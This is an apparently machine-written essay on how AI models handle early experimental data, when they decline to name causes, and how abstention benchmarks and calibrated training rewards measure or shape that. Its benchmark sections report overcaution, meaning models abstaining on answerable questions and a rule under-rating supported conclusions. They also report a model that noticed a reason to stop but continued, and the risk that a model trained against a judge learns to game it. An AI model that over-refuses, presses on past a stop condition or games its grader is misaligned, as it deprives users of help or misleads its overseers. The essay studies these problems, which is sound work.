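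Confidence about causes is even harder to judge. A shop that keeps its old test results can check whether its estimates of sales differences were calibrated, meaning they were right as often as the stated confidence implied. Few shops could do the same for explanations, because few test them. If an assistant says there is a 40% chance that the shorter form caused the difference, most managers have no record of tested explanations to compare that with.

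### Letting the decision settle it

A 62% chance is enough to choose which of two finished pages to show tonight, but far too low to justify rebuilding every form on the site. An assistant that knows what the manager is deciding can ask how serious a mistake would be and how soon better evidence will arrive. Similarly, monitoring committees in medical trials act on weaker evidence of harm than they require for benefit.

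This approach has problems too. The assistant often doesn't know what the decision is, and a manager who wants a "yes" can describe the decision in a way that gets one. The assistant's behaviour is also less predictable than under a fixed rule, so a company will find it harder to check. Based on the arithmetic below, I still think this is the best of the three approaches, provided that the assistant waits when it can't find out what is at stake.

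### What waiting is worth

Suppose again that the true differences from this shop's redesigns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Given the day-two data, the true difference for the new page has a mean μ of 0.06 points and a standard deviation σ of 0.196 points. If switching pages costs nothing, shipping the new page now gains 0.06 points on average.

If the team could learn the true difference first, it would ship the new page only when that difference was positive. The average gain would be

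μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a value and φ is the height of its curve there. That comes to 0.06 × 0.62 + 0.196 × 0.38, or about 0.11 points. No test reveals the exact truth, but the same method gives the value of finishing this one:

| What the shop does | Average gain in purchase rate after the choice |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old page | 0 |
| Ships the new page on day two | 0.060 points |
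| Finishes the test and ships only if the new page is significantly ahead | 0.056 points |
| Finishes the test and keeps whichever page is ahead | 0.096 points |
| Learns the true difference before choosing | 0.112 points |

Finishing the test helps a good deal if the shop then keeps whichever page is ahead. If the shop requires a statistically significant result before switching, the benefit of waiting disappears, because it will often keep the old page when the new one is modestly ahead and probably better. A shop might still require significance if new pages are expensive to maintain or it wants a reliable record of which changes work. But an assistant shouldn't assume that a result has to be significant before anyone can sensibly act on it.

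Waiting also loses some sales. Half of the shop's 1,000 daily visitors already see the new page, so continuing the test gives up the expected gain only on the other 500. That is 0.3 sales a day, or about 23 over the remaining 77 days. After the test, the better-informed choice brings in about 0.36 more sales a day than shipping on day two would have, which makes up for the lost sales in about nine weeks.

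If the shop then keeps the chosen page for a year, it ends up about 110 sales ahead, less than 1% of its annual sales. Waiting is the right choice here, but the benefit is small. The eleven-week test would end too late to help with a checkout page built for a ten-day sale.

### A forced choice or a possible harm

Suppose the shop's licence for both pages runs out tonight, and the shop can renew only one. Either would cost the same. The manager has to choose tonight, so advice to wait for 39,500 users per group wouldn't help. The assistant should recommend the new page, say that it is only modestly more likely than the old one to be the better page, and warn that any gain will probably be small.

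That recommendation assumes that a gain and a loss of the same size matter equally. The 0.06 points is 0.112 points of possible gains minus 0.052 points of possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If a lost sale hurts the shop more than about 2.2 times as much as an extra sale helps it, perhaps because disappointed customers never return, the old page is the better choice even though the new one is probably ahead.

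Signs of harm can also make waiting riskier than acting. Suppose the new page has double-charged three customers and the old page has double-charged none. If both pages were equally prone to this fault, all three cases would fall on the same page a quarter of the time, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that the new page sells more. The assistant should still tell the manager to pause the new page and check the payment log today.

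Pausing costs about 0.3 sales a day, or £3 if each sale brings in £10 of profit. If the fault is real, the page will double-charge about 1.5 customers a day. At £50 each for refunds, staff time and lost goodwill, that is £75. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that the new page is at fault. (The prices are invented, but the gap between them is large enough that the advice would survive quite different ones.)

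### When to withhold a cause

An explanation of the new page's lead may be wrong because the page isn't better, or because it is better for another reason. Suppose the redesign shortened the form, enlarged the button, added a payment method and introduced a progress bar. Suppose also that only one of these changes could have mattered, and that each could have raised sales by the same amount. The day-two numbers are then equally probable under all four explanations, so they give no reason to prefer one over another.

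If the team favoured none of the four explanations beforehand, each has a one in four chance of being right when the page is better. The page has a 62% chance of being better, so each explanation has a 15.5% chance of being right overall. A confident reply that the shorter form made the page better would therefore be wrong 84.5% of the time. If the team then shortened its other forms, the change would be worthwhile only if the benefit of being right were more than five times the harm of being wrong.

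More users won't show which of the four explanations is right, because the test compares two whole pages. Each would still have a one in four chance of being right after eleven weeks, so an assistant that promises an explanation at 39,500 users per group is promising too much.

This suggests four conditions for declining to name a cause:

- The effect isn't established.
- Several explanations fit the data about equally well.
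- Someone is likely to act on the explanation.
- Better evidence is cheap to get.

The first two conditions make the explanation likely to be wrong. The other two mean that a wrong explanation would do harm and a delay would do little. All four hold for the product manager's question on day two, so the assistant should decline the part of it that calls for an explanation.

The case for declining weakens when any of them fails. Suppose the server log shows that 20 people pressed the old page's payment button, got an error and left, while nobody had this trouble on the new page. The difference in sales is no more significant than before, but the assistant now has direct evidence of a fault and should report it without waiting until day 79.

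### When to answer anyway

The assistant should put possible harm first, because delay could hurt people who didn't ask for the experiment. It can report a worrying sign without claiming that the new page caused it. For example, it could say, "There have been three double charges, all on the new page. Please check the payment log now."

A team planning its next test may also want hypotheses about what might explain a lead. The assistant should offer some, say that they still need testing, and suggest a way to test each one. For example, if the shorter form is responsible, fewer people should abandon it halfway through. If the new payment method is responsible, the extra buyers should mostly be using it.

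Sometimes no more data will arrive. A company may have discontinued the product, or a disease may be so rare that a hospital will see only twelve patients in a decade. An assistant should defer only when it can name a date or sample size to wait for, and in these cases it can't. It should give its best interpretation of the existing data and explain the limits, because declining leaves the decision to whoever has the strongest opinion.

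The last exception is an explicit request for a best guess. A manager who writes "I know it's early, but which way would you bet?" has already accepted the uncertainty. The assistant should pick the new page and put the odds at a little better than even. If the manager asks for a guess about the cause, the assistant can give one, adding that the sales figures don't support it any more than the other explanations. People can abuse this exception by asking for a best guess and then presenting it as a finding. Putting the odds in the same sentence as the guess makes that a bit harder.

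### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers' published norms allow this kind of deferral but not a vague refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". On day two, Claude would fall short of this by saying either "the new page works", which is too confident, or "the data tell us nothing", which is not confident enough.

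The constitution also forbids creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A reply that opened with the 35% lift and mentioned only in a closing caveat that this meant 14 extra buyers could break this rule even if every figure were correct.

Askell and colleagues are just as concerned about excessive caution. They write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and their examples of bad behaviour include wishy-washy answers, needless caveats, and condescension about people's ability to handle information. They also object to "epistemic cowardice", or being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone. A vague deferral could fit that description, but "The new page is 14 buyers ahead, and the test needs 39,500 users per group" is specific enough for the manager to check and dispute.

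The constitution allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the assumption clear. This reasoning doesn't extend to explaining the new page's lead as if it were real, because the product manager probably hasn't noticed making that assumption and would take the explanation as confirmation. It does apply if the manager asks, "Supposing the lead is real, what might explain it?" The constitution similarly treats brainstorming as something other than a sincere assertion, which fits the exception for labelled hypotheses.

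OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, two of which bear on early data. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

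The revised Spec also warns models against deciding on a user's behalf. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model undermines human agency and risks paternalism when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Anthropic similarly says that Claude can voice concerns but should still respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. So if the manager hears that the evidence is weak and ships the new page anyway, the assistant should help with the launch without repeating the warning at every step.

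An earlier revision dealt more directly with questions like the manager's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The difference between false and unsupported matters here because the premise that the new page sells better is unsupported on day two but may well turn out to be true.

These norms are general, and applying them to an A/B test takes judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Models also don't always follow the norms. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. That score covers far more than the handling of uncertainty, so a model could do much better or worse with early data.

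### How people read uncertainty

Attaching a probability to an estimate helps only if readers understand the probability roughly as intended. There is some reason to doubt that they will, because Lytsy and colleagues found misreadings, and Tversky and Kahneman found overconfidence among the psychologists they questioned. Readers like these would probably take "62% likely to be better" as stronger support than it is.

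In both studies, people were interpreting research results, which isn't quite the same as reading a chat reply, because a manager can ask an assistant what it meant and the assistant can correct a misunderstanding it notices. Still, the studies suggest some precautions.

The assistant can describe chance in terms of the test itself. For example, "Two identical pages would differ by at least this much about one time in seven" conveys a p-value of 0.14 without using the term, which people often misread. The assistant can also say which claim is in doubt, because "it's still early" leaves the manager to work out whether the sales figures, the lead or the explanation is uncertain. It can put the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, since the manager may paste only one sentence into a slide, or another assistant may broaden the claim when summarising the reply for the quarterly report.

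A range can also give the manager more information than a verbal hedge like "possibly better." From "between half a point worse and 3.3 points better," the manager can see that a loss is possible and roughly how bad it could be.

### Three replies to the product manager

Suppose the manager pastes in the four numbers, mentions that the redesign has a shorter form and a larger button, and asks why the variant is winning. This would be a poor reply:

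> The new page is ahead by 35%, which is a great early result! The shorter form makes the page easier to complete at the point where customers are most likely to give up, and the larger button makes the next step obvious. It's still early, but this is a strong signal. You could roll the page out to everyone and shorten the form on your sign-up page too.

The assistant notes that "it's still early" but ignores this in its recommendation. It treats the lead as real, chooses two causes that have no more support in the numbers than any others, and applies them to a page that nobody tested. Because the reply is fluent and practical, the manager has little reason to suspect a problem.

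The next reply errs the other way:

> I can't interpret these results because they aren't statistically significant. The sample is too small to draw any conclusions, and many factors can influence conversion rates. I recommend consulting a statistician before making decisions.

The manager doesn't learn how small the sample is or what size would be enough. The data do support some conclusions. The new page clearly isn't broken, since it had 54 purchases, and the confidence interval suggests it is unlikely to lose much more than a tenth of sales. This could have given some reassurance to a manager who was worried about disaster.

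The assistant can borrow a pattern from philosophy of science. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that every scientific output should state both the claim that the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't. Here, the assistant can say that the new page is 14 buyers ahead among the first 2,000 users, but that the evidence doesn't support the claim that it sells better. People easily move from the first claim to the second, which Li calls "claim drift", and saying outright that the second is unsupported makes this easier to notice.

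> The new page is ahead, with 54 buyers against 40 from 1,000 users each. Two identical pages would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so I can't tell yet whether the new page sells better, and any reason I gave for the lead would be a guess. It could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point worse to 3.3 points better. How many users did you plan for? To detect a 10% improvement, you'd need about 39,500 per group, or eleven weeks at your current traffic. I'd keep the test running and check that both pages are taking payments correctly. If you have to choose today, I'd pick the new page, but I'd expect a much smaller gain than 35%.

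The assistant gives every figure the manager needs and declines only to explain the cause. It includes a date as well as a sample size because eleven weeks may be longer than the manager expects, and the manager might prefer to test a bolder change. The last sentence of the reply covers a forced choice, so the manager doesn't have to ask again and the assistant doesn't have to ask about the decision before giving a useful answer.

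Li lists four remedies for a claim that goes beyond its evidence: collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its scope or change its status. In the reply, the assistant asks for data from more users, says "ahead" instead of "better", and limits the claim to the users seen so far. If the manager wants explanations, the assistant can present them as hypotheses instead of findings. Li's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show that readers misunderstand such replies less often.

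An assistant with access to the shop's past tests could add one more sentence: "Most of your redesigns have changed sales by less than 5%, so my best estimate of the real gain is about 1.5%." Without that record, it shouldn't give an estimate. It should also leave out the explanation of sampling noise for a manager who clearly knows the statistics, such as one who writes "n = 1,000 per arm, p = 0.14, fixed horizon of 39,500".

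### Replies about the spike and the pilot

For the app's jump in comments, the assistant can compare the day with earlier ones and ask for what is missing:

> Tuesday's 492 comments were 23% above your average of 400 and the highest count in 60 days. Even if nothing had changed, nearly half of all 60-day periods would include a day that high, so there may be nothing to explain. That estimate could change if your weekdays are usually busier than your weekends. Could you send me the daily counts so I can check? I'd start looking for a cause if the next three days stay well above 400.

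Here the end point is three days away and waiting for it does no harm, so the assistant has little reason to speculate before then. If the count were 800, the reply should start with possible logging faults, since a fault may still be corrupting the data. If the user mentioned a notification sent that morning, the assistant could ask for separate counts for people who received it and people who didn't.

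The pilot's investigator can't wait for more data, because the trial is over. Suppose nine of the twelve patients improved:

> Nine of your 12 patients improved. Because there was no comparison group, I can't tell how many would have improved without the treatment, so the pilot doesn't show whether it works. You can use it to judge whether a larger trial is practical. How many patients did you approach, how many joined, and how many finished? If it would help with planning, I can also suggest ways the treatment might work and what you'd need to measure to tell them apart.

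The investigator may have wanted a paragraph for a grant application, and the assistant can still write one from the recruitment and drop-out figures. The offer to discuss mechanisms is also useful, because a larger trial can test an explanation only if its designers know beforehand what to measure. If any of the twelve patients had a serious side effect, the assistant should report that first, even though a single case can't show that the treatment caused it.

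## How can one test whether an assistant holds back at the right times?

An assistant could give the recommended reply on day two of the checkout test and much the same reply on day 79, when the test is over and the manager needs a verdict. That assistant would get full marks on a benchmark made up only of early data. A fair test therefore also needs cases that call for a firm answer, and it has to measure whether the assistant can distinguish them from cases that call for holding back. Existing benchmarks do some of this, mostly with questions that have no answer.

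### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. A question can be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, because it rests on a false premise or asks for a personal opinion, or because the answer may have changed since the model was trained. In other cases the user's meaning is unclear or the question lacks a necessary fact. For example, a dog owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

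The researchers tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less than the ordinary models they were built from, even on maths and science questions, which such training focuses on. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

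Later studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with 83 people. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the people did. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then kept reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) covers instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

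Commercial models of late 2025 still had the same weakness. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on parts of AbstentionBench. The three abstained on 62–68% of maths problems with a missing fact and on 56–67% of questions with a false premise. (The percentages fit samples of only about 50 and 30 unanswerable questions, so the differences between the models mean little.)

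An assistant can notice a reason to stop and still go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with tasks that it should stop. When the reason to stop came up during the work, GPT-5.5 stopped in 68% of runs. It found the reason but went ahead anyway in 28%, and it never found the reason in only 3%.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a check that flagged a question whenever four models all disagreed with its label. It flagged about a third of the questions in two datasets. One was the medical set on which recall had been close to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues had tried to make its questions unanswerable by deleting all but the first sentence about the patient, but many remained answerable. For example, one asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers "mastectomy"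 as an option. In the other dataset, the model is told to reply only "A" or "B" and is then marked wrong for doing so. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the four models came from the same research project and could share mistakes, but the labels in examples like these are hard to defend.

### Committing too soon in medicine

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for it in five models. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from American and African medical exams and removed the right answer from half of them. The models could abstain, but on average they chose one of the wrong answers about 70% of the time.

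The researchers then added a safety prompt that told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident, and the average fell to 48%. The table shows the results for the American questions.

| Model | Wrong answer chosen, ordinary prompt | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |

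Grok 3 improved the most on the questions without a right answer, but it became less accurate on the questions that still had one. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average. Anyone who looked only at the questions without a right answer would rank Grok 3 first and miss the accuracy it lost by being more cautious.

The safety prompt includes the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." That rule is reasonable for an exam question with no right answer, but it would be a bad one for the manager who has to choose a page tonight or for a patient who needs urgent care.

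Handler and colleagues also used 861 realistic health conversations. When the patient had left out important details but nothing suggested danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73–96% of cases. For example, when one patient described recurrent hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. The models failed less often when the conversation contained signs of a possible emergency, responding without suitable urgency in 5–36% of cases.

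The models seem to have responded much more to signs of danger than to gaps in the information. Questions about a checkout page rarely contain such signs, so if this pattern carries over, they are the kind an assistant is most likely to answer too soon.

### Too much caution

Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because the models they tested seldom abstained when they should have answered, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both included an option to abstain.

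| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% |

Averaged over all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points. Abstention rates therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on about half of the questions in both versions. A test that used only the questions without a right answer would have made Sonnet look far more discerning than Sol, although removing the right answer changed Sonnet's abstention rate almost as little as Sol's.

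These questions are hard, and no experts checked them. A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain even when the answer is there. If a model abstains mostly because it doesn't know the subject, its abstention rate is a poor measure of whether it can judge evidence.

*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) reports a more extreme case of excessive caution, this time in a fixed rule. The study used 96 conclusions drawn from 16 small sets of papers. Human checkers had rated 61 of the conclusions as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported. A language model extracted the evidence from the papers, and the rule turned it into a rating.

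The rule rated only 2 of the 61 moderately supported conclusions as moderate. It rated 22 as weak, 16 as uncertain and 21 as having insufficient evidence. The rule matched the human ratings 3% of the time, while calling every conclusion moderate would have matched them 64% of the time. But it never rated a weak conclusion as moderate, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only overstatement.

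The rule went wrong because its check for reasons to doubt a conclusion came before its check for support. For example, it could rate a conclusion as uncertain because the papers lacked outside validation, even when the conclusion went no further than what the papers had measured. Almost all evidence lacks something, so even with data from the full 39,500 users per group, an assistant that worked this way could still decline to say that the new page sells more because nobody had tested it in another country.

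The available ratings also mattered. The human checkers had used only "moderate" and "weak", so a rating of "uncertain" could never match theirs. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash the two extra options without the rule, all three became more cautious. The extra options accounted for about 63% of the gap between the rule and a model choosing directly between two ratings. Assistants may similarly choose "not enough data" more often when a test explicitly offers it.

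### Missing facts and noisy data

None of these benchmarks shows whether an assistant can handle early data, because most of them remove information needed to answer a question. The dog owner's question, for example, lacks only the dog's weight. If the owner adds that the dog weighs 10 kg, the assistant can fully answer the question with a dose of 50 mg.

The checkout test on day two has no such gap in its results, because the manager knows exactly how many people saw each page and how many bought something. But the 14 extra buyers could easily be luck, and no single fact would change that. Each additional visitor hardly affects the answer. The result becomes more certain gradually, over tens of thousands of visitors, so there is no moment at which the question becomes answerable.

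A model can often spot a missing fact by reading the question carefully. To recognise noise, it has to compare the size of a difference with the size of the sample, and a question about 1,000 users can be worded just like one about 39,500. Skill at spotting missing facts is therefore weak evidence of skill at recognising noise, and vice versa.

Removing the right answer from a list is even less like the problem of early data. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The description of the patient hadn't changed, so a doctor who knew the answer before would still know it, and the option that counted as correct was, strictly speaking, false.

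Early data can also lack a needed fact. The manager's four numbers, for example, don't include the planned sample. These benchmarks reward an assistant for asking for the plan. But even with a complete plan, the assistant couldn't tell on day two whether the new page sells better.

Benchmarks also tend to sort replies into answers and abstentions, which doesn't suit early data. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply with caveats as an abstention. By that definition, "It is early, but the shorter form is probably removing friction" might count as an abstention, although it names a cause that the data don't support. The recommended reply from the previous section might not, because it ends by recommending the new page if the manager has to choose today.

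### A proposed test

A better test, proposed here, would use simulated experiments, in which the true effect is known. Liu's comparison of agents at equal false positive rates already covers part of what this test would measure, but those agents always had a complete dataset and no planned interim looks to consider.

The test could first draw a true difference for each redesign from the shop's assumed record, in which most changes alter sales by less than 5%. A program would then simulate the purchases and put the totals into a message. Only the numbers and the plan would change between messages, while the rest of the wording, including the description of the redesign and the question "Why is the variant winning?", would stay the same.

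Here are four versions of that message. In each, the new page is ahead by 12.5%.

| Users per group | Buyers, old page and new page | Standard errors from zero | Probability that the new page is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 and 45 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 200 and 225 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 800 and 900 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 39,500 | 1,580 and 1,778 | 3.5 | 99.8% |

An assistant that reacts to the 12.5% will reply in much the same way to all four, as will one that has learned to be cautious about any A/B test. Only an assistant that takes the sample size into account will move from "too early to say" to "the new page sells more". The message has to include the shop's record, because without it the right probability is open to dispute.

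A second set of cases would keep the numbers fixed and vary the plan. As on day 40 of the checkout test, the same lead at 20,000 users per group can be a win under one plan and fall short under another, while the probability that the new page is better stays at 96%. An assistant should therefore change its verdict with the plan but keep its probability the same, and a single score for caution couldn't measure whether it did both.

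The test also needs plenty of cases where the data justify a firm answer, and the new page shouldn't win all of them. In some, the old page should be clearly ahead. In others, the two pages should finish almost level after 39,500 users each. That result rules out a gain of more than about 7%, and the assistant should say so instead of asking for more data. A few cases should contain an obvious fault, such as a new page on which nobody has bought anything. The assistant should flag these on day two.

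### Three separate scores

Each reply would receive one score for its verdict, one for its stated probability and one for what it claims about causes.

Suppose the test has 60 early cases, in which the assistant should defer, and 40 finished ones, in which it should give a verdict. A verdict is right if it fits the data and the plan. The table compares four invented assistants.

| Assistant | Early cases deferred | Finished cases judged correctly | Share of all 100 cases right | Combined score |
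|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Always picks the leading page | 0 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 38% | −5 |
| Nearly always defers | 58 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 66% | 17 |
| Tells the cases apart | 51 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 70 |

If only the early cases counted, the assistant that always defers would come first with 100%, and the most useful one would come third with 85%. Counting all 100 cases ranks them correctly here, but only because enough of them are finished. With 90 early cases and 10 finished ones, the assistant that always defers would score 90% and beat the useful assistant's 85%.

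The combined score avoids this by adding the percentage of early cases deferred to the percentage of finished cases judged correctly, then subtracting 100. An assistant that always defers gets 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, whatever the mix of cases, and one that never defers can't get above zero either. An assistant can score above zero only by treating early and finished cases differently. The test could also deduct extra points for declaring the wrong page the winner, since that does more harm than an unnecessary delay.

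After the assistant has replied freely, the tester would ask, in fixed wording, how likely the new page is to be better. Asking this first might prompt the assistant to think about uncertainty when it otherwise wouldn't have. The tester can then score the stated probability against the simulated truth. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the new page is better, 0 if it isn't). Lower scores are better.

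On the four versions of the message above, an assistant that always said 50% would have an average score of 0.25. Always saying 95% would average about 0.18, and giving the right probabilities would average 0.12. Always saying 50% does worse here than always saying 95% because the evidence is strong in two of the four cases. No other set of answers has a better expected score than the right probabilities, which also makes such scores attractive as training rewards.

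Claims about causes need a separate score because the two pages differ in several ways. The program could make one change, such as a new payment method, responsible for the extra sales. In half of the cases, the message would include a log showing that nearly all the extra buyers had used the new method, and the assistant should name it as the cause. In the other half, there would be no log, and naming any cause as established would count as an error, even if the guess was right. The assistant wouldn't lose points for hypotheses it clearly labels as untested.

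A test like this has sampling error. If an assistant's true rate of premature verdicts is 5%, a test with 400 early cases would typically measure it to within about 2 percentage points. Liu found that agents sometimes give different answers to the same data, so testers should run each case more than once.

### Can a model mark the replies?

Benchmarks usually use another language model to judge the thousands of replies they collect. AbstentionBench used a small Llama model to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and the model was right in 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. Such errors can make assistants look more alike than they are. If a judge misclassifies 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies, an assistant that defers 90% of the time will appear to defer about 80% of the time, and one that defers 10% of the time will appear to defer about 20% of the time.

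A judge model's mistakes are more serious when they depend on wording. Handler and colleagues found that their safety prompt reduced premature closure in the health conversations by 4–8 points, according to a judge model. The prompt also told the models to express uncertainty clearly, so if uncertain-sounding phrases influenced the judge, part of the improvement could be a change of tone. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because a program can count which option a model chose.

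The judges in that study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were also two of the five models under test. Their agreement on premature closure had a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each judge found premature closure in 30% of replies, they would disagree on about 13% of all replies. The main results used GPT-5.4's judgements, which ranked GPT-5.4 itself best on the health conversations but Claude Opus 4.7 best on a separate set of 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers.

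Pan and colleagues used the same small Llama model to reward their own model during training and to grade it afterwards. A model trained this way may learn to give answers that the Llama model classifies as abstentions but a person might not.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Two members of Zhu's team disagreed on a quarter of the explanations they both scored, so a judge that matched one of them perfectly would still have disagreed with the other.

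The proposed test would rely less on a judge, who would need to read only the claims about causes. A program can score the probability, and the assistant can confirm its verdict by choosing from a short list after its free reply. Without knowing which model wrote the reply, the judge could answer a narrow question, such as whether it presents the shorter form as an established reason for the lead.

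The researchers could also test the judge by editing replies. The judge's answer should change if they add "because the shorter form removes friction" to a reply that named no cause, but not if they add only "it's still early" to a reply that already named one.

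## How can an assistant be trained to hold back?

A developer can prompt a model to hold back, though this may make it less accurate on questions that have an answer. Using fixed code to calculate the numbers makes them correct but doesn't change what the assistant concludes from them. Training can change those conclusions, but models learn to guess from the way they are usually graded.

### Why training rewards guessing

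*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

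The same scheme is a standard reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. On day two of the checkout test, the new page has a 62% chance of being better, based on the shop's record. Naming it the winner would earn 0.62 points on average, and "too early to tell" would earn none. Even naming the shorter form as the cause, which has a 15.5% chance of being right, would earn more points on average than declining to name a cause.

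### Putting a price on mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer. If that threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its probability of being right is above t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) The average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is zero when p is 0.75. The table shows an assistant's average score for naming the new page as the better one, on day two and with a lead of 900 buyers to 800 among 20,000 users per group.

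| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Day two (62% likely to be right) | 20,000 users per group (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.80 | 0.60 |

A confidence threshold of 0.5 suits a manager who must pick a page tonight, and 0.9 suits one who wants to rebuild every form on the site. The threshold has to be in the question because otherwise the choice of penalty determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher, and developers would argue about which penalty is fair.

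Kalai and colleagues base their proposal on an argument about incentives and didn't train a model with it. They acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are too few categories. For example, a reply that gave the manager all the numbers and a date for a verdict would score 0, the same as a flat refusal.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can instead reward the probability that a model states. This needs a proper scoring rule, which is a score that a forecaster can expect to do best on by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected squared error is

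p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. On day two, the expected error is 0.24 if the model states 62% and 0.34 if it states 95%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines this with the usual reward for correct answers. The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. It earns a point if the answer is right, and loses the squared difference between its confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true probability of being right, p, earns p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the most likely answer. It would earn an average of 0.38 for naming the new page with 62% confidence and 0.14 for naming the old page with 38%.

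Some proper scoring rules would teach the model to write nonsense. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and it has no upper limit. Naming the new page with an honest 62% confidence would then score 0.62 − 0.66, or −0.04, on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence would score exactly 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds the one point given for a right answer.

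Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had deleted. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
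| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
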